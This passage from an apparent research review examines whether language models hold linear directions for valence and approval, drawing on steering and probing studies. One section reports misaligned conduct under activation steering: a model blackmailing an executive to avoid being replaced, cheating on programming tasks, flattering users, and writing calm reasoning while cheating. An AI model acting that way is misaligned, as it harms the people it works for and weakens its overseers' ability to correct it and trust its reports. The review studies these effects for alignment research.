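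The line was slightly bent. Lyngbaek and colleagues computed two further directions, from negative to neutral and from neutral to positive. All three directions would be parallel if the line were straight, but the averages of the three groups formed a triangle, and the cloud of sentences was curved. Neutral sentences seem to share something besides being halfway between good and bad. Lyngbaek and colleagues don't say what, but one possibility is that neutral sentences describe things, while sentences at both extremes express feelings.

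The bend hardly affects ranking, but it does affect steering. Suppose negative texts average (0, 0), neutral ones (2, 1) and positive ones (4, 0). The sentiment direction is then (1, 0), and moving a neutral text two units along it leads to (4, 1), which has the same sentiment score as the positive average but is one unit away from it. Approval could easily have the same shape, since acts that people would neither praise nor blame probably have much in common.

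### A moral direction in BERT

The best-known attempt to find right versus wrong in embeddings is a 2021 preprint. Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, studied BERT, a model that Google had released in 2018 and trained to fill in missing words. As *semanticfa* recounts, averaging BERT's vectors over a sentence represents the sentence's meaning rather badly. Schramowski and colleagues therefore used Sentence-BERT, a version with further training on pairs of sentences. Their procedure had four steps:

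1. They chose 64 verbs, some positive, such as "smile" and "thank", some negative, such as "murder" and "slander", and some in between, such as "go" and "eat".
2. They put each verb into ten questions, including "Should I …?", "Is it okay to …?" and "Is it polite to …?", and averaged the ten embeddings.
3. They ran a principal component analysis on the 64 averages and took the first component, m, as the moral direction.
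4. They scored any new phrase by the dot product of its embedding with m, and divided by the most extreme score, that of "kill people", so that scores ran from −1 to 1.

The first component accounted for 25.64% of the variance, compared with 14–15% for randomly chosen verbs. Schramowski and colleagues mistakenly call 25.64% the majority. The second and third components had almost no correlation with people's judgements.

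To obtain those judgements, the researchers put yes-or-no questions such as "Should I kill time?" to 29 people at their university in Darmstadt, and then to 234 people from ten countries through an online platform. The share of people who said yes correlated with BERT's scores at 0.78 in the first group and 0.79 in the second.

These questions cover much more than morality. Whether one should have savings is a question of prudence, and "Is it polite to …?" is about manners. The direction is therefore closer to general social approval than its name suggests, which makes it more relevant to value anchoring.

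Schramowski and colleagues also tested the direction on 966 pairs of short statements that differ in a few words, such as firing a gun at a paper target and firing it at a person. The direction correctly identified the more acceptable statement in 84% of the pairs, without any training on such pairs.

Finally, they used the direction to keep GPT-2 from writing toxic (rude or abusive) text. Before GPT-2 added each word, BERT scored the passage with each likely next word added. The procedure discarded any word that took the score below a threshold, but always kept at least five. With a threshold of 0, the share of toxic prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation fell from 71% to 31%. For harmless prompts, it fell from 29% to 7%. With the best alternative they tested, the shares were 49% and 17%.

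This uses a direction to change what a model writes, but it tells us little about whether a direction would remain reliable under optimization. GPT-2 generated the words and BERT scored them, but neither model was trained using the other. An example from the paper also suggests that the score rewards nicer wording even when nothing in the prompt calls for it. GPT-2 tended to continue the prompt "I'm 99 percent sure it was someone being an" with an insult. With the threshold at 0, one continuation was "employee or contractor", and with the stricter threshold of 0.5, one was "angel in my life".

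### Verbs, context and pleasantness

The direction depends heavily on the choice of the 64 verbs. Schramowski and colleagues repeated the procedure with three sets of verbs drawn at random from the thousand most common in English, and the resulting directions correlated with people's judgements at 0.64, 0.60 and −0.01. A different set of strongly good and bad verbs gave nearly the same direction as the original. Principal component analysis needs no labels, but the researchers supplied similar information by picking verbs that differed mainly in being good or bad, and the analysis returned that difference.

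The verbs also dominate the scores of longer phrases. The table gives some of the scores alongside people's answers on the same scale.

| Action | BERT's moral direction | University group | Online group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helping | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Helping a thief | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Killing people | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
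| Eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Eating humans | −0.7 | −1.0 | −0.7 |
| Having a gun to defend myself | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0.0 |

BERT's scores reflect context to some extent. Killing time scores very differently from killing people, and the score for helping a thief has the right sign. But helping old people scores only slightly better than helping a thief, and eating meat scores almost as badly as eating humans. The correlation can be 0.78 despite such errors because many of the questions concern extremes, like murder and greeting a friend, that the verb alone is enough to separate. Schramowski and colleagues add that BERT sometimes has trouble with negation, which is a serious fault because a moral judgment can depend on whether someone did or did not do something.

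A deeper problem is that the positive and negative verbs come from lists based on pleasantness, described in an earlier paper by the same group, *BERT has a Moral Compass* (Schramowski, Turan and colleagues, 2019). The lists contained the verbs whose vectors were closest to a set of pleasant words, such as "rainbow", "vacation" and "cuddle", and those closest to unpleasant words, such as "cancer", "vomit" and "poverty". The resulting "Dos" include "picnic", "brunch" and "nuzzle", which are pleasant but not duties, and the "Don'ts" include "rot", "stink" and "miscount".

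That paper checked the lists against a dictionary of word sentiment and counted the agreement as support. It also used an earlier method, which compared each question with a yes and a no answer, to give verbs moral scores. These scores correlated with the verbs' pleasantness at 0.88 in BERT and 0.73 in an older model. The paper presents the higher correlation as a sign that BERT has a better moral compass, but a higher correlation also makes the score less useful for distinguishing what is right from what is pleasant.

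The same mixture appears in Fitz (2023), *Do Large GPT Models Discover Moral Dimensions in Language Representations?*, a search for fairness in OpenAI embeddings. Fitz built the direction by adding up five differences between opposite phrases. One was "it was joyous" minus "it was sad", and another subtracted a phrase about prison and punishment from one about freedom and reward. Both of these would lower the score of a just punishment. Fitz found that sentences describing fair and unfair acts formed two separate clusters, but the method had sorted the sentences along this direction before clustering them, so some separation was to be expected.

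### A direction for wellbeing

*Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings* (Freire, Tan and colleagues, 2024) uses pleasantness itself as the target. Its data come from part of ETHICS, a collection of test questions about moral concepts. Each item in this part has two short scenarios, and the task is to pick the one that is more pleasant for the person in it. In one item, the person eats either an apple that turns out to be sour or a laundry detergent pod. Paid workers wrote and ranked the scenarios from the point of view of a typical American, and other workers ranked them again.

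Freire and colleagues embedded the training scenarios with text-embedding-ada-002, an OpenAI embedding model from 2022, and computed the principal components. They used the training labels only to learn which end of the first component was the pleasant one and where to set the cutoff. On new pairs, this single direction gave the correct answer 73.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT-large, trained on the full set of labelled pairs, had scored 74.6%.

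The near tie reflects BERT's performance as much as the direction's. The best result among all the models that Freire and colleagues tested was 81.8%, using 300 components instead of one, which suggests that much of the information about pleasantness in embeddings lies outside the first component. Other researchers had already reached 88% with GPT-4 through advanced prompting alone. All these models are old now, and the exact scores matter less than how the direction was found.

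As with the 64 verbs, the result depended heavily on the choice of data. The component is the largest source of variation among scenarios that people had written to differ in pleasantness, and Freire and colleagues acknowledge that using such scenarios is a form of supervision. The result also varied with the model and the wording of the prompt, and the 73.9% figure came from one of the better combinations. Larger DeBERTa models sometimes did worse than smaller ones when only the first component was used.

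Accuracy here measures only whether the direction ranks two scenarios in the right order. A direction could rank every pair correctly and still treat a sour apple as nearly as bad as poisoning. That kind of error sent Arthur over the bridge in Christiano's example. The workers also removed items on which they substantially disagreed, so the test contains few cases where it matters whose judgement the direction follows.

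Above all, the test counts the more pleasant option as correct even where people would approve of the less pleasant one. If it compared a patient who hears a comforting lie with one who hears an unwelcome diagnosis, the expected answer would probably be the lie, so a direction that represented approval after reflection would be marked wrong for ranking the diagnosis higher.

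## Valence directions inside language models and their effect on choices

A direction can rank scenarios by pleasantness without affecting what a model does, so to find out whether a model relies on valence, researchers have to change its activations while it writes or chooses. In 2023, Tigges and colleagues used probes to identify linear directions for sentiment in the intermediate layers of language models, according to *Negative Before Positive* (Venkatesh, 2026). Later studies cover many emotions instead of only the contrast between positive and negative, and several test how adding or removing valence affects a model's choices.

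### Emotion vectors in Claude

The most detailed of these studies comes from Anthropic. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, computed a vector for each of 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5:

1. They listed 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate".
2. For each word, Claude wrote 1,200 one-paragraph stories about a character who feels that emotion, with 12 stories on each of 100 topics.
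3. They ran the stories back through the model and averaged the residual-stream activations in each one, starting at the 50th token, when the emotion should be apparent.
4. They averaged these activations over all the stories for an emotion and subtracted the average across emotions.
5. They collected activations on emotionally neutral text, found the principal components that account for half of its variance, and removed those components from every vector.

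Step 4 cancels whatever all the stories have in common, and step 5 reduces the influence of properties unrelated to emotion.

The vectors respond to situations as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user reports feeling great after taking Tylenol and asks for help getting more. When Sofroniew and colleagues changed only the dose, from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active in the later layers, although the user still sounded cheerful.

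The emotion vectors differ most in valence. Their first principal component accounts for 26% of the variance and runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism. Across 45 emotions that people rated in an earlier study, it correlates with valence at 0.81. The second component accounts for 15% of the variance and correlates with arousal at 0.66. Sofroniew and colleagues find this unsurprising because they would expect a similar result from a simple embedding model. They treat it as a check that the method works.

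The vectors track the emotion relevant to the current text rather than a lasting mood. On the user's words, they mostly reflect the user's situation. At the last token before Claude's answer, they correlate with the answer's emotional tone at 0.87, compared with 0.59 at the end of the user's message. Anyone using valence as a training signal would have to decide where to measure it, because the same conversation could score low while Claude reads about a bereavement and high when it begins a loving reply.

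### What steering did to preferences

Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 64 activities and asked Claude to choose between every pair in both orders, for a total of 4,032 questions. They converted the choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, formatting data into tables 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583.

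They then measured the activation of each emotion vector while Claude read about each activity. Activation of the "blissful" vector correlated with the activities' Elo scores at 0.71, and activation of the "hostile" vector correlated at −0.74.

To test whether the vectors influence choices, the researchers steered half of the activities and left the rest unsteered. They added a vector only at the tokens describing a steered activity, at half the typical length of the activations there. Steering with "blissful" raised an activity's score by 212 Elo points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that Claude had chosen half the time against some alternative would be chosen about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across the 35 vectors tested, those that had correlated more strongly with preference also tended to shift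 it more (r = 0.85).

This shows that valence affects choices, but it doesn't separate valence from approval. The activities that Claude ranked highest and lowest differ in both, since defrauding pensioners is wrong as well as unpleasant to think about. The steering vectors have a similar problem, because people blame others for being hostile. A vector for grief, which is unpleasant but blameless, would better isolate the effect of valence.

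### What steering did to conduct

Flattery better separates pleasantness from approval after reflection, because it is pleasant but doesn't win that approval. According to The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about emotions*, activating the "happy", "loving" and "calm" vectors made Claude agree with users' inaccurate statements. *The Geometry of Yes* adds that suppressing positive valence reduced the flattery but made Claude harsher. After reflection, most users would presumably approve of an assistant that corrects people kindly, which neither end of the direction produces.

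Two other tests involved more serious misconduct. Anthropic's research summary *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes a scenario in which Claude handles email for a fictional company. Claude learns that another AI system will soon replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of the model used blackmail in 22% of trials across a set of such scenarios, but the released version rarely does. In the other test, Claude faced programming tasks that it could pass only by cheating.

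| Change to the activations | Valence of the emotion | Effect on conduct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More "desperate" | Negative | More blackmail and more cheating |
| More "calm" | Positive | Less blackmail and less cheating, but more flattery |
| More "happy" or "loving" | Positive | More flattery |
| Less "nervous" | Negative | More blackmail |
| Moderately more "angry" | Negative | More blackmail |
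| Much more "angry" | Negative | Claude reveals the affair to the whole company |

Valence is not a good substitute for approval, because pushing a model towards the positive end does not consistently improve its conduct. Nervousness is unpleasant, but reducing it in Claude leads to more blackmail, perhaps because nervousness had made it hesitate. Making Claude calmer reduces two kinds of misconduct but increases a third.

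The tone of Claude's output also did not reliably reflect its internal state. When Anthropic's researchers added the "desperate" direction to its activations, Claude cheated more, but in some cases its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical.

Critics have questioned what the vectors represent. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) points out that stories about desperate people are also stories about people with few options and little time, so the method can't tell whether the "desperate" vector represents the emotion or the situation. If it represents the situation, steering with it might make Claude act as though it had run out of options. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) objects that real emotions reorganize how a person thinks, for instance by narrowing attention, and that Claude's vectors don't. That objection bears on whether Claude has emotions,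 but value anchoring requires only that the model represent a concept and act on it.

### The same structure in open models

*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) repeated the first part of the study on two small open models, Gemma-4-E4B and Apertus-8B, because outside researchers can't inspect Claude's activations. It used the same 171 emotions but only nine stories for each, and had each model read both its own stories and the other's. The first principal component again correlated with human ratings of valence, peaking at 0.83 in Gemma and 0.76 in Apertus. These figures somewhat overstate the correlation because they come from the best of 40 layers in Gemma and 31 in Apertus.

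The correlation peaked at different depths in the two models. In Apertus, it was near zero for the first half of the layers and then rose sharply. In Gemma, it was high in the early layers and collapsed later. The overall arrangement of Gemma's emotion vectors changed little at that point, so the model may still have represented valence, but no longer as the largest difference between the vectors.

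The direction also changed from layer to layer. In Apertus, with its own stories, the cosine between the valence directions at any two layers stayed between −0.49 and 0.49. A researcher would have to locate the direction separately at each layer, and even then the story collection would affect the result. Van der Ben and colleagues did no steering, so their replication is evidence that valence is present but not that it affects behaviour.

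Radwan (2026), in *Nine Emotion Centroids*, supplies some causal evidence for open models. Radwan averaged the activations for about 50 short texts on each of nine emotions, and took the first principal component of the nine averages as the valence direction v. The next step was to remove it from every activation, at every layer and token:

x → x − (x·v)v

where v has length 1. The models then had to classify sentences as positive or negative, a task on which guessing would score about 50%.

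| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after removal | Average loss from removing a random direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | 88.0% | 82.5% | 0.15 points |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 84.4% | 68.6% | 0.88 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6% | 50.5% | 0.08 points |

Qwen3-8B could no longer do the task. Llama lost only 5.5 points, so it must have been able to use sentiment information from other directions as well. Removing a random direction is an easy comparison, since a random direction contains very little of any concept. Removing a prominent direction for another concept, such as formality, would have been a harder test.

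Adding the direction back while the models wrote text gave nearly the opposite ranking. It steered the Llama and Mistral models but not the Qwen and Gemma models. A model can thus depend on a direction to recognise sentiment in what it reads even if that direction does not control the sentiment of what it writes.

### A bent line and an uneven push

Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, used Reddit comments that human raters had labelled using 27 emotion categories and a neutral one. They asked Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B to name the emotion in each comment and kept only the activations for correct answers. For every pair of emotions, they trained a linear probe to tell the two apart and treated its accuracy as the distance between them.

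A map drawn from these distances is V-shaped, with neutral comments at the point and positive and negative emotions along the two arms. It matched the valence and arousal ratings in ANEW better than chance at 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral's 32. The shape agrees with the slight bend that Lyngbaek and colleagues found in sentiment embeddings, but Choi and Weber conclude that a straight line is still a good approximation. Their maps cover only fairly clear cases, because Gemma named the right emotion for about 19% of the comments and Mistral for about 14%.

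The labels in this collection include "approval" and "disapproval", and few others in this area mention approval. But the labels describe what a comment expresses, so they don't help distinguish approval from its expression.

In a separate experiment, Choi and Weber asked the larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct to write one sentence and steered it along the probe direction between anger and joy. Three people rated 80 sentences from 1 to 10 without knowing how each was made.

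| Steering | Valence | Coherence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Towards joy | 7.29 | 8.45 |
| Towards anger | 1.08 | 2.43 |

The gap in valence is very large, and no rater's scores for the two groups overlapped enough to obscure it. But sentences steered towards anger were mostly garbled, and about 40% of their recognisable words were swearwords. Their low ratings show that raters found strings of profanity unpleasant, which is weaker evidence than low ratings for angry but intelligible sentences would be. The experiment also had no unsteered sentences for comparison. Llama's ordinary sentences may already be fairly cheerful, in which case steering towards joy did less than the rating of 7.29 suggests.

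Choi and Weber suspected that a straight push from joy to anger leaves the V and lands among activations the model never produces. They therefore tried going through neutral, adding one direction towards it and another away from it. The output had slightly more real words but was no more coherent (2.40, against 2.47 for the direct route).

### How much word choice explains

A model might appear to represent valence when it only detects words like "grief" or "pain". Anthropic's researchers tried to prevent this by forbidding Claude to use the name of the emotion or its synonyms in the stories. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) tests whether that precaution is enough. It applies the same rule to new stories about twelve emotions and represents each story by the average of fixed word vectors, which ignore word order and context. These averages separated each emotion from the other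 eleven with an AUROC of 0.84–0.88, including on topics that were not in the training stories. They can do this because the remaining words still reveal the emotion, as when a grieving character visits a cemetery or folds a dead parent's clothes.

Decoding emotions from stories is therefore weak evidence that a model understands those emotions. The Tylenol test is better evidence because only the dose changed, and an average of word vectors would hardly reflect that 8,000 milligrams is dangerous.

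The problem is more severe in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (Bianco and Shiller, 2026), which studies how Gemma-2-9B weighs points against pain and pleasure. The model plays a game in which it picks 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points, but the prompt attaches a stated amount of pain or pleasure to one of the numbers. A linear probe on the final token distinguished pain prompts from pleasure prompts perfectly (AUROC 1.00) at the first two layers.

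The probe's success at such an early layer suggests that it detects the word "pain" or "pleasure". The pleasure prompts follow the same template as the pain prompts, with "pleasure" in place of "pain", and a single layer can copy information about that word to the final token. Bianco and Shiller also scored each probe on the prompts they had used to fit it. The template they describe yields only a few dozen different prompts, and a probe with thousands of weights can separate almost any two groups that small.

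The researchers compared the probe with a bag-of-words classifier, which uses only counts of words and two-word phrases. It scored 0.259, or 0.741 with its answers reversed, and they accept that word choice may explain much of the probe's success. The baseline score is suspicious, though. If one group of prompts contains "pain" and the other contains "pleasure", counting a single word should separate them perfectly, and a fitted classifier has no reason to do worse than guessing. The gap between 0.741 and 1.00 probably comes from a fault in the baseline, so it doesn't show that the model represents anything beyond the word.

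Their steering results also suggest that the direction plays a weak role. Without steering, the model's score for answering "2" exceeded its score for "3" by 1.25. A very strong push towards pleasure at layer 15 raised this margin by 0.94, and an equal push towards pain lowered it by 1.56. An equal push along the direction that directly favours the token "2" over "3" raised the margin by about 50. At layer 13, pushing towards pleasure instead made "3" more likely.

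The model's ordinary choices were inconsistent too. It gave up a point for pleasure in 98% of trials when the prompt gave the intensity of the pleasure as a number, but in fewer than 1% when the prompt used a phrase like "very intense". Bianco and Shiller examined only the first 16 of the model's 42 layers, so valence might matter more in later layers.

### Good news and bad news

Subtracting negative texts from positive ones assumes that the two are opposite ends of one scale. Venkatesh tested this on three small open models with up to 3 billion parameters, using 100 sets of messages like these:

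- Good news: the writer has just been accepted into their dream PhD programme.
- Bad news: the writer has just been rejected from it.
- Neutral: the writer has just received an email about it.

The method is called activation patching. Venkatesh ran a model on the good news and saved its activations, then ran it on the neutral message and replaced the activations at one layer with the saved ones. If the model became more likely to answer with a word such as "congratulations", that layer carried information about the good news. Venkatesh repeated this for every layer, then did the same with the bad news.

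Good news typically had its greatest effect 53–66% of the way through the model, and bad news 14–27% of the way through. One interpretation is that models process the two separately, much as people react faster to threats than to rewards. Venkatesh also offers a simpler explanation, that words like "rejected" and "denied" are distinctive enough for early layers to recognise without much context.

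The study's main control doesn't distinguish between these interpretations. For 69–85% of the sets, depending on the model, good news raised the score and bad news lowered it. This rules out a model that reacts only to the topic, but not one that reacts to the words "accepted" and "rejected". The scoring is also lopsided, because the main list of negative answers is mostly bland words like "okay" and "noted", and "sorry" is the only clearly sympathetic one. Two other word lists gave the same pattern of positive and negative scores, though they didn't always rank the messages in the same order.

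Steering showed a similar asymmetry. Adding the good-news direction made the models' expected answers more positive for 92–100% of neutral messages. Adding the bad-news direction had little effect in the two Qwen models and made the Llama model's answers more positive, the opposite of the intended effect. A single difference of means at one layer may therefore capture one end of valence much better than the other. If approval works the same way, a direction that reliably detects blame might be poor at distinguishing what people admire from what they tolerate.

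### Two zones and one hidden difference

In most steering experiments, the model can see the words it wrote under steering and might be responding to those. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) describes an experiment designed to remove this possibility. Berg and Kaiser built a valence vector for each of seven open models from short passages written by another AI model. Half of the emotional passages express contentment, absorption in a task, relief or serenity, and the other half express distress, frustration, weariness or dread. The vector is the difference between the means of the two halves, with the ten largest principal components of neutral passages removed.

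The basic experiment has four steps:

1. The model receives two meaningless labels, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2. Chance decides which of them Berg and Kaiser will steer.
2. The prompt tells the model that it is in one of the zones and asks for a few sentences about its experience there. This happens six times for each zone.
3. During all the turns about one zone, Berg and Kaiser add the valence vector at the model's middle layer. During the other zone's turns they add nothing.
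4. They switch the steering off and ask the model which zone it would like to continue in.

Their measure is the choice margin,

m = log p(steered zone) − log p(other zone)

where p is the probability that the model gives to each label. A margin of 0 means no preference.

The model became more likely to choose a zone after positive steering and less likely after negative steering. This alone proves little, because steering also changed the descriptions of the zones. Under negative steering, one model described a terrifying zone where the silence crushed its chest, and that description would be reason enough to choose the other zone.

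Berg and Kaiser used the model's key-value cache to look for an effect of steering beyond the words in the conversation. The cache stores numbers that each layer computes for each token and that the model reuses when processing later tokens, so it retains traces of the steering after the steering stops. Berg and Kaiser had the model process the same conversation again without steering, which produced a second cache for identical text. If the margin were 1.2 with the original cache and 0.5 with the new one (invented numbers), the words would account for 0.5 and the traces in the original cache for 0.7.

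In OLMo-2-32B, the model they studied most closely, both effects grew with the strength of the steering. But steering had still influenced the text, and the model might have favoured a zone because its hidden state matched the mood of the words. The fixed-text design deals with this:

| Design | Who wrote the descriptions | Which caches they compared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | The model, under steering | The original cache and one rebuilt without steering |
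| Fixed text | The model, without steering | One cache built with steering on a zone's turns and one built without |

In the fixed-text design, every condition contains the same words, and steering is off when the model chooses. The hidden effect remained about as large as before. Random directions of the same length had much smaller effects, which centred on zero. Directions for indoor versus outdoor, large versus small and fast versus slow also had smaller effects than the valence direction in the models where the valence effect was clear. When Berg and Kaiser asked which zone the model would rather avoid, the effect reversed, so steering had not just made the model more likely to repeat a label. The effect appeared even when the descriptions were blank and the conversation contained only the zones' names.

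The effect was robust in five of the seven models (OLMo-2-32B, Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3-14B, Mistral-Small-24B and Llama-3.1-8B). In Qwen3-32B it appeared only when the model was asked which zone to avoid. Gemma-3-27B tended to reject whichever zone had been steered, and strong steering also impaired its recall of the descriptions. Neither size nor model family predicts where the effect will occur, since Qwen3-14B shows it but the larger Qwen3-32B does not show it reliably.

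### A property of the zone

The hidden valence might act like the model's memory of its own bad experience or like a fact about the place. Berg and Kaiser rewrote the fixed descriptions so that a person called Maya visited the zones instead of the model. Steering the model during Maya's visits changed its own choice about as much as steering it during its own visits, with ratios of 1.08, 1.01 and 0.99 in the three models tested.

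They then put both visitors into one conversation and added a third person, Sam, who had never been to either zone and had no information about them. A careful reader would have had no basis for predicting which zone Sam would choose, but the model's predictions shifted at least as much as its own choice had. The model seems to have treated the steered zone as good or bad for anyone.

This makes the vector more like an evaluation of a thing than a private feeling. It brings valence a little closer to approval, which is also a judgement of something outside oneself. But approval depends on who is judging, and here the model assigned the same preference to everyone.

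### Where the link to choice comes from

OLMo's developers have released versions of the model from several stages of training, so Berg and Kaiser could look for the stage at which valence begins to influence choice. They gave each version the same conversations, with and without steering.

| Version | Training it has had | Effect of hidden valence on choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base | Predicting text | Nearly absent |
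| Supervised fine-tuning | Imitating example answers | Small |
| Direct preference optimization (DPO) | Learning from pairs of preferred and rejected answers | Close to its final size |
| Final | Rewards for answers that a program can check | Slightly smaller than after DPO |

The valence vectors from the four versions pointed in nearly the same direction. The base model already represented valence, and preference training seems to have connected that representation to the model's choices.

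The first row may have a less interesting explanation, which is that the base model didn't treat the question as a choice. A base model continues text and has little practice at answering questions about what it would like to do. This one also hardly favoured a pleasant zone over one full of dread, even when the descriptions were visible. The explanation works less well for the second row, because fine-tuning on example answers already teaches a model to respond to questions, yet most of the increase came later, with DPO. All of this evidence comes from one family of models.

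Wentworth hoped that ordinary training would lead a model to use its existing concept of human values as a stand-in for human judgements. Similarly, DPO rewards the answers that raters preferred, and the model came to choose what its existing valence direction marks as good. But if preferred answers are usually warmer and more cheerful than rejected ones, the easiest concept for the model to reuse is pleasantness rather than human values.

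In a last experiment, Berg and Kaiser gave OLMo tools to apply or cancel the steering, which they called an "adjustment" and did not explain. The model cancelled strong negative steering on about 35% of turns, compared with 4–5% for positive steering and about 7% for random directions. But it didn't seek out positive steering. It tried the tool in 13.5% of conversations after strong positive steering and in 10% after no steering, a difference that chance could easily explain. In this experiment the model could read its own gloomy output before deciding, so that text may have prompted it to cancel the steering.

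### What this establishes for approval

In several models, valence meets the first two conditions for anchoring. A linear read-out detects it, and changing it changes what the models choose, even when the visible text stays the same. This evidence is narrow, because choices between meaningless zones are very different from decisions that matter to people. Other researchers have fitted a preference vector to choices between real tasks and built vectors from rewarded and punished episodes.

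None of these experiments does the same for approval. The passages behind Berg and Kaiser's vector describe soup simmering on a stove and a driver who can't find a parking space, and nobody would approve or disapprove of either. The zone experiment could test approval if the vector came from passages that separate approval from pleasantness, such as a nurse who gives a patient bad news honestly and a salesman who charms a customer into a ruinous loan. If the model then favoured the zone steered towards the nurse, pleasantness couldn't explain the choice.

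## Whether "good" can be separated from "true" and "going well"

English speakers use "good" for a kind act, a sound argument and a plan that is working, and "right" for both a just decision and a correct sum. A model that learns from English text might therefore represent approval, truth and success along overlapping directions, and several experiments suggest that models do. The overlap matters for anchoring because a model could raise its score along such a direction by agreeing with people, or by being confident, without doing anything they would approve of.

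### An axis for support that also fits pleasantness and truth

Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, looked for the direction behind a model's verdicts. They gave the open model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct 175 value statements on 40 topics, such as the claim that abortion should be a legal option. The model answered A for support or B for oppose, and in a second version it rated its support from 0 to 9. Lu and colleagues recorded the activation at the last token before the answer. They then computed the first principal component of the activations for 134 of the statements, chosen so that the model supported about as many as it opposed.

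At layer 28 of 48, where the two answer formats gave the most similar directions, this component accounted for 26.3% of the variance and correlated with the model's choices at 0.892. Support was unsurprisingly the largest difference between the statements, given how Lu and colleagues had balanced them. They also computed an axis in the same way for each of two other tasks and compared it with the support axis, with more surprising results.

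| Task | Axis | Correlation of scores with the support axis | Correlation of the directions themselves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Say whether a word is positive or negative | Valence | 0.964 | 0.556 |
| Say whether a claim like "a comes before b" is right or wrong | Truth | 0.995 | 0.640 |

They concluded that the model represents what is good and what is true on one shared dimension, which they named the Valence-Assent Axis ("assent" means accepting a claim). Steering along the axis also made the model judge news headlines more positively. When the model had to pick one of two words, steering pushed it towards "correct" over "incorrect" but had no significant effect on pairs like "apple" and "banana".

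The last two columns of the table differ so much because the correlation of scores depends on how the tested texts vary. Suppose each activation consists of two numbers, and the claims about letters differ only in the first. The directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) have a cosine of only 0.28, but a claim at (s, 0) scores 0.8s on both, so the scores correlate perfectly. In the real task, the largest difference between prompts is probably whether the model is about to answer "right" or "wrong", and any direction that picks up this difference will rank the claims in nearly the same order.

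The 0.995 is therefore good evidence that the support axis distinguishes claims the model accepts from claims it rejects, but it does little to show that goodness and truth share a direction. The support and truth axes are roughly 50 to 56 degrees apart. They overlap far more than chance would produce, but removing the truth axis from the support axis would still leave about 77% of the support axis's length.

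The valence axis is also not a pure measure of valence, because a quarter of its positive and negative word pairs concern truth or reasoning, such as "true" and "false" or "logical" and "illogical". Some of the overlap between good and true was therefore already in the word list.

### Steering towards false conclusions

Lu and colleagues next tested whether the axis affects only the final answer or also the reasoning. They asked models to reason step by step about claims, such as the claim that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet. Without steering, Qwen2.5-32B correctly wrote that i comes after h and rejected the claim. With strong steering towards assent, it wrote that i comes before h and accepted the claim. The 14-billion-parameter model sometimes correctly wrote that "house" comes first but still accepted the claim.

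Steering also affected which facts the models used. Asked whether toads are frogs, a model steered towards "no" described the differences between them, and one steered towards "yes" explained how biologists classify them. On debatable statements, the models' arguments moved gradually from opposition to support as the steering went from negative to positive. Another AI model rated 66.7% of the arguments as sound at the strongest negative setting and 36.7% at the strongest positive one. This gap may exist because 8 of the 30 statements are conspiracy theories or pseudoscience, such as the claim that the Earth is flat, and no sound argument supports them.

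The main results held in all eight models tested. Each had a support axis in its middle or later layers, and steering along it changed verdicts on both value statements and headlines. On factual questions, steering against the truth made every model more likely to invent false premises that fitted a false answer, and larger models were no more resistant. However, five of the eight are Qwen2.5 models, and the alphabetical-order test included only the four models, all Qwen, that were accurate enough at the task.

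### Goodness or saying yes

All these tasks ask for a verdict, and Lu and colleagues measured the activations just before the model gave it. The axis might therefore represent that the model is about to say yes, and have little to do with goodness.

Several of their results fit this reading. The order of two letters is neither good nor bad, yet in five of the eight models the support axis is closer to the truth axis than to the valence axis. In seven of the eight, scores along the axis predict the model's own answers about letters better than they predict the correct ones. For Gemma-2-9B, the AUROC is 1.00 for its own answers and 0.71 for the correct ones. The factual questions also include some where "yes" is bad news, such as whether a person can become addicted to heroin after trying it once. Steering upwards pushed the models towards "yes" on these questions overall, which a direction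 for goodness would not be expected to do. Comparing the questions where "yes" is welcome with those where it is unwelcome would be an easy first check.

The word-pair results suggest the opposite. The prompt contains only a row of Xs and two words, in varying order, so the model has no claim to accept. Steering still moved it towards the positive word. But in about a third of the pairs, such as "moral" and "immoral", the negative word is the positive one with a negating prefix, so steering might favour affirmation over negation. Results for only the pairs without such a prefix, such as "kind" and "cruel", would be more informative.

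Reversing the questions would settle the matter. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) describes a test of this kind on networks of language models that discuss a claim. The networks tended to drift towards affirming the claim. The researchers registered their predictions in advance and reversed the wording, so that the true position was sometimes to affirm the claim and sometimes to deny it. The networks drifted towards affirming the claim in both cases.

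The same approach would work for the support axis. The table shows how the number of "yes" answers should change when researchers steer upwards, in the simplest case, where the axis represents only one thing.

| Question | If the axis is goodness | If it is truth | If it is saying yes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is this headline positive? | More | No change | More |
| Is this headline negative? | Fewer | No change | More |
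| Is this sum right? | No change | More | More |
| Is this sum wrong? | No change | Fewer | More |

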